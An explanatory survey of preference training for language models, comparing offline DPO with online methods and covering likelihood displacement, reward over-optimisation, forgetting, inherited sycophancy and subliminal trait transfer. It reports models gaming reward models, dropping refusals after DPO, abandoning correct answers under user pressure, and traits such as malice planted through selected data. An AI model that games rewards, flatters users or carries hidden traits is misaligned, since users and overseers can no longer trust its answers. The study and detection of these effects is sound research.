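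Olmo 3 Instruct learned from a preference dataset of other models' responses. The online stage of Apertus 1.5 takes its prompts from that dataset but replaces the responses with ones its own policy generates. The policy generates 12 responses per prompt for the 8B model and 8 for the 70B model, where generation takes more compute.

The training pipelines of two models from late 2026 differ just as much. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that first imitates a teacher, then goes through a short DPO stage, and then through reinforcement learning runs separated by brief SFT stages. Its developers use SFT to introduce particular abilities and reinforcement learning to sharpen them. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model for mathematics and web search that is trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning, with no DPO stage. Preference pairs may be less useful for a model like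 this because a program can check many of its answers.

The best order for the stages is also an open question. Olmo 3 puts DPO before reinforcement learning, and Apertus 1.5 puts it after. The Olmo 3 experiments only compared DPO before RLVR with no DPO, so it is unclear whether DPO would have helped more after RLVR. Using it then might have restored the chat ability that the 32B model lost during RLVR.

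## Training stability on each route

Developers often prefer offline training because it is stable, which is partly why the Olmo 3 team kept DPO. The data cannot change in response to the policy's mistakes, and developers have no generator to keep up to date. But a smoothly falling loss is weak evidence that an offline run is going well, because the DPO loss can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely.

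Take $\beta=0.1$ again, and suppose that training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 6. The margin is

$$0.1\times\big(-2-(-6)\big)=0.4,$$

and the loss is about 0.513. In the earlier example, where the chosen response rose by 2 and the rejected one fell by 1, the loss was 0.554. The loss is now lower, although the chosen response is only 0.14 times as likely as it was before training.

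The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, as in Song and colleagues' example with three responses. If the chosen and rejected responses had each started at 30%, the combined probability of all other responses would have risen from 40% to about 96%.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They showed that training on a single prompt with one-word answers is enough to cause it, though earlier work had attributed it to long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten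 runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

The explanation lies in how a model scores its next token. It multiplies its internal state $h$ by a vector $W_z$ for each possible token $z$, and a higher product means a higher probability. For one-token responses,

$$\log\pi(y^+)-\log\pi(y^-)=(W_{y^+}-W_{y^-})\cdot h,$$

so widening the gap pushes $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. The score of any other token then changes in proportion to $W_z\cdot(W_{y^+}-W_{y^-})$.

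Suppose each vector is a single number that measures negativity, with 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". The update direction is $1-2=-1$. A step of size 1 lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, which widens the gap as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 1. Starting probabilities of 60% for "No", 30% for "Never" and 10% for "Yes" would become 41%, 8% and 51%. This happens because what "No" and "Never" have in common cancels out, and the remaining difference points towards "Yes".

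In longer responses, the similarity of the internal states along the two texts plays the same part. Razin and colleagues measure it with the CHES score,

$$H^+\cdot H^- -\lVert H^+\rVert^2,$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the chosen and rejected responses. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses lost probability, while pairs with low scores made the chosen responses more likely. Counting how many words two responses shared did not predict the effect.

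Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the preferred and rejected responses were often as similar as "No" and "Never". Training with DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%.

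The starting policy had written all this data, so the failure occurred even without an initial mismatch between policy and data. DPO on human-labelled refusals and non-refusals from a varied set of other models caused no displacement. Training on only the 5% of self-generated pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores also prevented the drop in refusals. When the researchers kept more than about 15% of the pairs, refusals fell again.

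### How later fixes fared

A common way to keep the chosen response likely is to add an SFT loss on it. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, this stopped the fall in refusals, though filtering the data raised refusals further. The weight on the SFT loss needs careful tuning. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested five weights between 0.01 and 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval result with 0.03.

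Keeping the chosen responses likely may not protect a model's other abilities. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B eight times on preference pairs about company filings. The loss combined a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over a response's length with an SFT term weighted at 0.5. The chosen responses kept roughly their original likelihood, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected ones less likely. Accuracy barely changed for extracting details from filings, but it fell by 3.5 points for writing tool calls and by 30 points for sorting queries into five categories.

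The preference data covered neither extraction nor sorting, so missing data alone does not explain why only sorting got worse. Most of the chosen responses were analyses of about 200 words, while the sorting task required a bare label. Yuan suggests this difference in format as a cause but did not test it. The experiment also had no run without the SFT term, so it cannot show whether the term limited the damage.

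Other fixes change the penalty. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a term that stops unseen responses from gaining probability merely because both responses in a pair have lost it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement to the shape of the KL divergence. For a response whose probability is $t$ times its reference value, the KL penalty is proportional to $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t=1/e\approx0.37$ instead of at $t=1$. This is harmless when the penalty covers every response, since the probabilities must still add up to 1.

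The DPO loss is equally consistent with an objective that penalises only the responses in the dataset. Pipano and colleagues prove that if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy for that objective gives the dataset's responses at most 0.37 times their reference probability. Their method, SquaredPO, uses the penalty $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, where $t$ is the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability. This penalty is lowest at $t=1$. Using it replaces $\beta$ with $\beta/t$ in the loss, so the coefficient doubles when a response's probability halves.

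Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarise forum posts with both losses and with χPO, an earlier method that also changes the penalty. The table shows the win rate against the starting model after one, two and four passes over the data.

| Method | 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

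SquaredPO also made the chosen responses less likely, but by less than DPO did. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in every later pass with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. SquaredPO therefore makes long training safer, but it did not improve the summaries much. No method beat the starting model by more than two points, and stopping DPO after one pass would not have made the summaries any worse.

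Other tests of the fixes reached different results. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that MixDPO, which keeps difficult pairs in a planned curriculum instead of filtering them out, achieves better alignment scores than three earlier remedies (DPOP, Cal-DPO and the SFT term). In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on school mathematics with 20 versions of DPO, five times each. None of the alternatives, including DPOP and Cal-DPO, was significantly more accurate than plain DPO. Li did not measure displacement, so the result does not show that the fixes fail to prevent it. It does suggest that displacement often does little harm on ordinary tasks, and is most dangerous where the two responses in a pair are nearly identical and the opposite behaviour is harmful, as with refusals.

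### Over-optimisation and response length

Displacement was a minor problem in Lanchantin and colleagues' online and semi-online mathematics runs, where the chosen responses kept most of their probability and adding an SFT term brought no benefit. Online training fails more often because of what the scorer rewards than because of displacement.

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and training a policy hard against it also amplifies the model's errors. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the policy earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Tang and colleagues relate it to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their offline policies over-optimised too, so using a fixed dataset does not prevent it. An online policy, however, also drifts away from the responses that the reward model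 learned to score.

Length is the most familiar example. Suppose a reward model scores the longer of two equally good responses 0.2 higher. If the reference model assigns both the same probability, the optimal policy favors the longer response with odds of $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, that is about 7 to 1. With $\beta=0.01$, which Lanchantin and colleagues used for DPO on chat prompts, it is about 485 million to 1. Actual training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula shows how a slight bias in the reward can produce a strong bias in the policy.

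Lanchantin and colleagues, who saw this growth in length in their chat runs, suggest penalising length in the loss or training a less biased reward model. Longer responses can also make a model less safe. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that GRPO on UltraFeedback made responses much longer and led models to answer harmful requests in more detail.

In mathematics, training could instead make responses too short. Early in training, the policy's shorter solutions were more likely to be correct, so the chosen responses tended to be shorter than the rejected ones. In some runs, the policy learned to shorten its responses until they were too short to solve the problems, and its reward on held-out problems also fell. This happened even though a program checked the answers, so accurate scoring does not prevent the failure.

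Faster training and keeping the original reference model both made collapse more likely. In stable runs, responses gradually became longer. Dividing the GRPO loss by response length made training less stable, perhaps because this weakens the influence of long responses and so favours short ones.

### Entropy collapse

The policy can also become too predictable. The entropy of its next-token distribution measures how varied its choices are. With two possible tokens, entropy is 0.69 nats when they are equally likely and 0.06 nats when one has a probability of 99%. If entropy collapses, the policy gives nearly the same response to a prompt every time, so sampling more responses adds little information.

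This matters because online training on mathematics learns nothing from a problem whose responses are all right or all wrong. When the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that eight attempts include both outcomes is

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8.$$

In online sampling, a policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 34% chance of producing at least one correct answer in eight attempts. If the policy settles on its usual wrong approach and its success rate drops to 1%, that chance falls to 8%, so there are few opportunities to correct the mistake in training.

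Lanchantin and colleagues saw entropy fall sharply in their online and semi-online mathematics runs, with both DPO and GRPO. It fell less in chat, where the reward is a continuous score and progress is more gradual. They tried to prevent the collapse by rewarding entropy, but found it hard to keep entropy stable over a whole run. Entropy appeared steady in the offline run, but they measured it on training responses generated by the starting policy, so they may have missed a similar collapse.

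### Sudden divergence

Some DPO runs simply broke down. Lanchantin and colleagues report frequent cases in which training suddenly diverged, and they traced part of the problem to Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into weight updates. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and changes the weight by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon},$$

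where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The constant $\epsilon$ is there mainly to avoid division by zero, and it is usually tiny.

If a gradient stays near one millionth and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, Adam moves the weight by 99% of the learning rate, almost as far as it would with a gradient a thousand times larger. Adam therefore keeps making large and nearly random changes near a flat part of the loss, where small gradients are mostly noise. With $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, which Lanchantin and colleagues used for mathematics, the same gradient moves the weight by only 1% of the learning rate. The larger value made collapses less frequent but also slows learning, which a higher learning rate or a looser limit on gradient size can offset.

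A sync interval of 100 was too unstable to use in the chat runs, which kept $\epsilon$ at $10^{-8}$ and had a tighter limit on gradients. At that interval, the policy would go through all 1,000 chat prompts about three times before the generator received new weights. Either the smaller $\epsilon$ or this repetition could have contributed, but no experiment separated them. The instability also does not simply increase with the sync interval, because the fully offline run still produced a much improved model. But that model was the best checkpoint of its run, so the training may have become unstable later.

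Li's study tests stability more directly by repeating runs on both routes. At 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.61 points for DPO and 0.57 for a version of GRPO, so neither route was more predictable. Another online method, CISPO, cut accuracy from 31% to 5%. The offline method SimPO, which drops the reference model, left a 3-billion-parameter model worse than it started but gave the best result at 7 billion parameters. The choice of algorithm and model size affected reliability more than whether the data was online.

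### What a bad judge does in a loop

The offline route has a clearer advantage when the labels are very poor. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, which introduced DP3O, repeated its main comparison after randomly flipping 30% or 45% of the preference labels. Iterative DPO again judged the policy's new responses with a reward model fitted to those labels. The table gives the average of the win rates against the SFT model and against the dataset's chosen responses.

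| Method | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 49.13% | 37.62% |
| DP3O | 59.60% | 39.89% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 40.85% | 19.34% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 44.15% | 12.80% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 54.40% | 11.33% |

Flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies each preference's distance from 50% by $1-2\varepsilon$. If people prefer one response 90% of the time, the noisy labels favour it 66% of the time with 30% flipped and 54% with 45% flipped. With 30% flipped, the labels still contained a good deal of information, and the loop improved the policy every round and finished ahead of offline DPO. With 45% flipped, only a tenth of the original signal remained, and each round made the policy worse.

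Offline DPO remained stable mostly because it learned very little. Its win rate against the SFT model was 52%, close to the 50% expected if training had no effect. Iterative DPO's win rate was 24% after one round and 17% after three. Random preference labels would have left the policy near 50%, so the fitted reward model's errors must have been systematic.

Training in a loop strengthens such preferences in three ways. First, a reward model fitted to random flips can turn chance patterns into a rule and apply it to every new response, whereas the flips partly cancel out when the policy trains on them directly. Second, the judge picks the best and worst of eight responses, so it tends to pick the ones it most overrates or underrates. Third, the policy learns to write more of what the judge overrates, and the judge scores those responses by the same mistaken rule in the next round. The self-judging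 loops described earlier stalled because their pairs became too similar, but here the policy learned the wrong behaviour from its pairs.

The 45% condition is extreme. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, which would imply an error rate of about 16% if they all made errors independently and at the same rate. This result therefore gives a developer with ordinary labels little reason to avoid iterative training. The damage was already visible after one round, so a small check against trusted human labels at that point could have stopped it.

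### Forgetting earlier abilities

Training can also make a model worse at things it could already do. Two studies from 2025 favour online training on this measure, though both mainly compare reinforcement learning with SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested unrelated abilities. With GRPO, performance on the unrelated tests hardly changed as the model learned the new task. With SFT, the model could match GRPO's performance on the new task only by losing much more on the unrelated tests.

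The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, which accounted for 71% of the variation in the language-model runs. On-policy training tends to keep this divergence small because it adjusts the probabilities of responses the model already gives, while SFT can pull the model towards responses it would almost never have written. But limiting forgetting does not require sampling from the policy. In a small image-recognition experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with SFT on the correct labels that required the least change from the original model, which caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

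In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting in most settings, so they attribute GRPO's advantage to the on-policy data. SFT on correct answers written by the starting policy still caused considerable forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass over the data reduced it substantially. Occasional refreshes were similarly enough for semi-online DPO. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also found that SFT on answers generated in advance caused more forgetting than on-policy training.

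None of this transfers directly to DPO, which learns from rejected responses and uses a reference model to limit how far the model moves. Shenfeld and colleagues tested part of this difference by including SimPO, which is offline and learns from rejected responses but has no reference model. Both on-policy methods, one with negative examples and one without, retained more than SimPO and SFT, so the protection did not come from learning from negative examples.

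Li's later study did include DPO and found that no method caused much forgetting. After training on school mathematics at 1.5 billion parameters, every model stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's average on three general reasoning tests. Even SFT did no harm, perhaps because the learning rate was low. Chen and colleagues found that a low learning rate reduces forgetting. The test was too mild to show whether DPO causes more forgetting than online training when a model has to change a lot.

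A model can still forget earlier skills during online training. When Lanchantin and colleagues gave their mathematics-trained model further online DPO on chat prompts, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 58.7% to 33.3%, well below its level before either stage of training. When the chat training came first, the model kept its chat ability and reached 54.7% in mathematics. The KL penalty was a tenth as strong in the chat stage as in the mathematics stage, so the policy was freer to move away from what it had learned.

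## Behaviour inherited from the models that made the data

Synthetic preference pairs can teach a policy habits that a reader would not find in the pairs themselves. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues found that, during DPO, Olmo 3 7B Instruct became much more likely to abandon correct answers. They traced the change to the models that had written the training responses.

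### Sycophancy in Olmo 3

Sycophantic agreement means giving up a correct answer because the user objects to it. Blank and colleagues measured it with 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly at first. They objected to the answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". A model's rate is the share of answers it changed to wrong ones, averaged over the 11 objections.

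When the user objected without proposing a different answer, the model gave in 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RLVR. When the user named a particular wrong option, it gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. DPO therefore made the model more likely to give in to the milder objections, but it already gave in to nearly all of the stronger ones.

The DPO data do not obviously teach sycophancy, and if anything the individual pairs discourage it. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one exchange. A search of these found 11 conversations in which the user corrected a fact, and the assistant did not abandon a correct answer in any of them. A language model then classified 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones as showing any agreement with the user's views. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen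 one 10.6% of the time.

About half of the dataset is delta pairs, in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged responses from 23 models and picked the winners and losers. Training on the judged pairs alone gave a rate of 21.1%. Training on the delta pairs alone gave a rate of 38.1% in the detailed results and 35% in the paper's main text.

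On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. To see whether this difference affected the students, the researchers regenerated the delta pairs with 15 combinations of teachers from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 2 families. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The table shows six of the combinations, with each teacher's rate in brackets.

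| Wrote the chosen responses | Wrote the rejected responses | Student's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-3B (26.3%) | 13.8% |
| Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

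Llama-3.1-8B was sycophantic far more often than Qwen3-4B, yet training on its responses produced a much less sycophantic student. Qwen3-4B was less sycophantic than the student was before DPO, but training on its responses still more than doubled the student's rate of sycophancy. This is an example of delta learning, in which the student learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses rather than from the absolute quality of either.

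Reversing the original labels (last row) almost eliminated sycophancy, but it also taught the student to write like the weakest model. Accuracy on the full set of questions was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% with the original labels, largely because a fifth of the student's responses contained no readable answer.

The correlation has exceptions. Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, but preferring the 14B model's responses nearly doubled the student's rate of sycophancy. Larger models are often more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect other differences between large and small models.

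Tülu 3 8B provides a check on a different starting model. Training on its original preference data, in which a judge had labelled responses from a varied pool of models, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. DPO on new responses to the same prompts, written by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, raised it to 27.0%. Drawing responses from many models seems to dilute the habits of each one, but it doesn't remove the problem, since the judged half of Olmo's data also raised the rate. Blank and colleagues suggest that stronger models tend to be both more sycophantic and more likely to win the judge's comparison.

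### What the loss rewards

Pan and colleagues' formula for the best DPO policy implies that the loss rewards a response for being more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the loss rewards any habit more common in the first model's responses, including a more compliant manner.

SFT on the chosen responses does not compare them with rejected ones. It raised Olmo's rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other losses that use both chosen and rejected responses, including IPO and SimPO, gave rates between 32% and 45%.

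The contrast between the two writers doesn't by itself explain how a policy learns to back down from data in which nobody backs down. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a theory of how this can happen. They start from an approximation that holds fairly well in real language models,

$$\log P(r\mid p,s)\approx\psi(p,r)\cdot\phi(s),$$

where $r$ is a response, $p$ a prompt and $s$ a system prompt, which is a standing instruction such as "always reply in Spanish". The vector $\psi$ depends only on the prompt and response, and $\phi$ only on the instruction. Each instruction then corresponds to a direction, and almost every training example points very slightly towards it or away from it, even if the example has nothing to do with the instruction.

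A slight lean towards some behaviour in each preference pair adds up over a large dataset. Suppose each pair moves the policy by one unit, with 0.01 of that in the behaviour's direction and the rest in directions that vary at random. After 100 pairs, the policy has moved 1 unit in the behaviour's direction and about 10 units at random. After 100,000 pairs, it has moved 1,000 units in the behaviour's direction and about 316 at random, because the random movements mostly cancel.

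The researchers tested the theory with a method called logit-linear selection, which scores each pair by

$$w=\log\frac{P(r^+\mid p,s)}{P(r^-\mid p,s)}-\log\frac{P(r^+\mid p)}{P(r^-\mid p)}.$$

Researchers scored preference pairs by how much an instruction made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. From a dataset that contained no Spanish, they kept the pairs that scored highest for an instruction to reply in Spanish. A model trained on those pairs then replied in Spanish. Lecture notes from MIT interpret such effects as amplifying tendencies the model already had, not as giving it new information.

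A signal spread this thinly is hard to filter out. Blank and colleagues used the model's internal activations to find the pairs most closely associated with sycophancy, a method that had worked well for another unwanted behaviour. Removing 60,000 of these pairs did not reduce the rate of sycophancy. They also could not concentrate the effect by selecting pairs. Training on the 25,000 delta pairs with the highest logit-linear scores raised sycophancy by less than three points more than training on 25,000 random ones, and the number of pairs mattered much more than which pairs were used.

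### Subliminal learning

The best-known demonstrations of hidden transfer use data with no visible meaning. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers, then used the rest for SFT on a student model, a copy of the same base model. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the owl. The researchers called this subliminal learning and concluded that it required the teacher and student to share a base model.

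The effect depended on how the student was trained. Many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. The rank sets how many directions of change these matrices allow. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it, close to the starting rate of 8.9%.

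In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) disputed the claim in Nief and colleagues' title. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one with all weights trainable. But penalizing large weight changes and adding more unique data also strengthened transfer, so LoRA was not the cause in itself. A higher $\beta$ also strengthened transfer for DPO on pairs picked by logit-linear selection.

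This is a problem for developers, who might expect a stronger penalty to prevent unwanted changes and who often use LoRA to train cheaply. Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints lead a student model to learn a simple change that fits the data, and a preference for cats may be simpler than thousands of small adjustments to number sequences.

A teacher can also pass a preference to a student with a different base model, but the effect is much stronger when they share one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students on number lists and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two had different initial weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order,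 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

Using a teacher model from another family protects less against inherited behaviour when the data are ordinary text. Preference pairs picked by logit-linear selection affect models from several families, and Olmo learned its sycophancy from data made by two Qwen models.

### Preference leakage

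Inherited habits can also distort the evaluation meant to detect them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied judges related to the model that wrote the training data, where the two are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to one family. The student picks up the writer's style, and the judge then scores that style too highly. This differs from a judge's preference for its own outputs, because the judge is scoring a different model's outputs.

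In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and a separate copy of a student model was trained on each set of answers using SFT. Each of the three teachers then judged the students against one another. For a pair of students, the leakage score measures how far each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the pair's two teachers, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other teacher, its average is 50% and the score is 20%.

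| Pair of teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores in the last row mean only that GPT-4o and Llama gave similar verdicts, which would also happen if they shared a bias. In a separate comparison of model sizes, the smallest students showed the most leakage. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn repeated surface features such as formatting.

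These main results come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and concern models that write responses. Later evidence suggests that a model that labels responses can also transfer its preferences to the model trained on those labels. A developer therefore has reason to avoid evaluating the trained model with one related to either the model that wrote the responses or the model that labelled them.

### Whether online sampling avoids the problem

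With online sampling, the policy writes both responses in each pair, so the pair no longer reflects differences between two other models. But the responses still need to be scored, and a reward model can learn to give agreement higher scores in general if its training data reward agreement.

Experiments with deliberately biased judges show that scores alone can transmit a preference to a student model. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had an unbiased Qwen 2.5 7B write five number sequences per prompt. A second copy, told to love a particular animal, served as the judge. The researchers chose the sequence that this instruction made relatively most likely and rejected the one it made least likely. DPO on these pairs increased the student's preference for the animal, and swapping the labels decreased it. A second round with new responses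 sometimes strengthened the effect, but results varied between animals.

That experiment generated responses only once per round. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested fully online training with GRPO. Their students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers. The judge was normally the student's own starting model, instructed or fine-tuned to like one animal. The reward for each list was the log-probability the judge assigned to it. For each run, they trained a matching student under a judge that liked a different animal, and compared the two students after 80 updates.

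The student's preference moved significantly towards its judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, list type and animal pair. Removing only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed eliminated the transfer. That part was tiny compared with the part they shared, but GRPO rewards a response for beating others in its group, so even a slight consistent preference can affect the ranking.

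The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7%, and the students' actual answers rarely changed. No combination showed a significant effect when the judges came from the other model family or had 8 billion parameters. Judges that favoured rude or harsh answers shifted Qwen's descriptions of itself, but its implied choices between answers moved by at most one percentage point.

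Transfer was more consistent when the teacher gave richer feedback. Tang, Anand and Paulo also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. This passed on a preference for an animal in fewer training steps than SFT on number lists, even though they screened the text for references to the animal. The preference still transferred partly because the teacher's probabilities included the animal's name.

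Online sampling therefore removes the behaviour a policy would inherit from a teacher's responses, but the policy can still inherit behaviour from the scorer. The sycophancy that Olmo picked up from teacher-written pairs was far larger than any effect Kim and Choi measured, but the models, traits and lengths of training were too different for a fair comparison. Kim and Choi's reward was also unlike the ratings that a judge or reward model normally gives. A better test would train the same starting policy offline and online with the same biased scorer, then compare the sycophancy of the two resulting models. Olmo's results suggest that later online training won't necessarily undo an inherited habit, since RLVR left the model's sycophancy rate almost unchanged.

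### Checks before training

Reading the pairs is not enough to detect inherited behaviour, so the simplest precaution is to test the models that will write them. Testing the teachers with the questions and objections used on Olmo would have shown that one was more than 22 times as sycophantic as the other. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers that show the behaviour at similar rates, or having a judge select from a large pool. A developer would need to repeat the test for every behaviour of concern, and matching the rates may not be enough, as the Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B pair showed.

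A more ambitious approach is to search the data for traits that nobody has thought to test for. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found no validated way to do this for real models before training. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) have since proposed a method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Their method, SALVE, freezes the model and looks for the instruction that would best account for the training data.

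SALVE first replaces the system prompt with a block of adjustable numbers and tunes them to minimise the training loss. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The first attempt is often generic, so SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence, keeping the candidates that give the lowest loss. On number lists from teacher models that favoured a particular animal, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal.

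The method also works on preference pairs. Hu and colleagues used logit-linear selection to pick 25,000 real pairs that promoted either sycophancy or malice, then searched for the prompt that minimised the DPO loss. One prompt found for the malicious set began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI". For almost every model they tried, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which another model could identify the trait, while random pairs produced generic prompts.

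All these datasets were built to carry a trait, so it is unclear whether SALVE would have flagged Olmo's. A description can also miss the behaviour that matters. When Blank and colleagues told Olmo's SFT model that it was "extremely sycophantic", it changed its answers only slightly more often. On a separate set of questions, telling it to yield to social pressure raised the rate from 22.6% to 38.6%. SALVE could also raise false alarms, because it recovered traits from number lists that had little effect on the student.

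For online training, Kim and Choi propose checking the judge on responses from the starting policy. The developer gives the judge an unwanted disposition, then its opposite, and measures how the scores change. A second calculation estimates whether rewarding the favoured responses would push the policy towards that disposition. In the three of 12 tests with the weakest predicted push, the disposition did not transfer. In the other nine, the policy began to move in the predicted direction, though in two of them it later reversed. The check requires access to the policy's weights and the judge's probabilities, which rules out most commercial judges.

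A large enough trial run can catch what these checks miss. Olmo's SFT model had a rate of 12.5%. DPO on 10,000 random delta pairs raised it only to 14.3%, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise. The rate reached 27.3% with 50,000 pairs and 31.1% with 75,000, about the same as the released DPO model's rate.

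## What each route costs

Trial runs are affordable on the offline route because DPO is cheap. The DPO stage of Olmo 3's 7B Instruct model took 225 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour), while the same model's reinforcement learning took 3,777. At $2 per hour for an Nvidia H100, the price Ettinger and colleagues assume, DPO would cost $450 and reinforcement learning about $7,600. Both GPU-hour counts come from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), a full account of the computation behind Olmo 3.

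These costs cover only the final runs. A developer also pays for labels, generating the responses, engineers' time and all the earlier experiments.

### The price of a label

Human labels are usually the largest expense for teams that buy them. *The Economics of Alignment*, a post on a personal blog, puts a human comparison at $0.30 to $0.67 and attributes the higher figure to a study by Lee and colleagues comparing AI feedback with human feedback. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost $30,000 to $67,000, excluding project management, and would take weeks or months to collect. The range is second-hand and only a rough guide, since a labeller needs far more time to compare two long technical answers than two short summaries.

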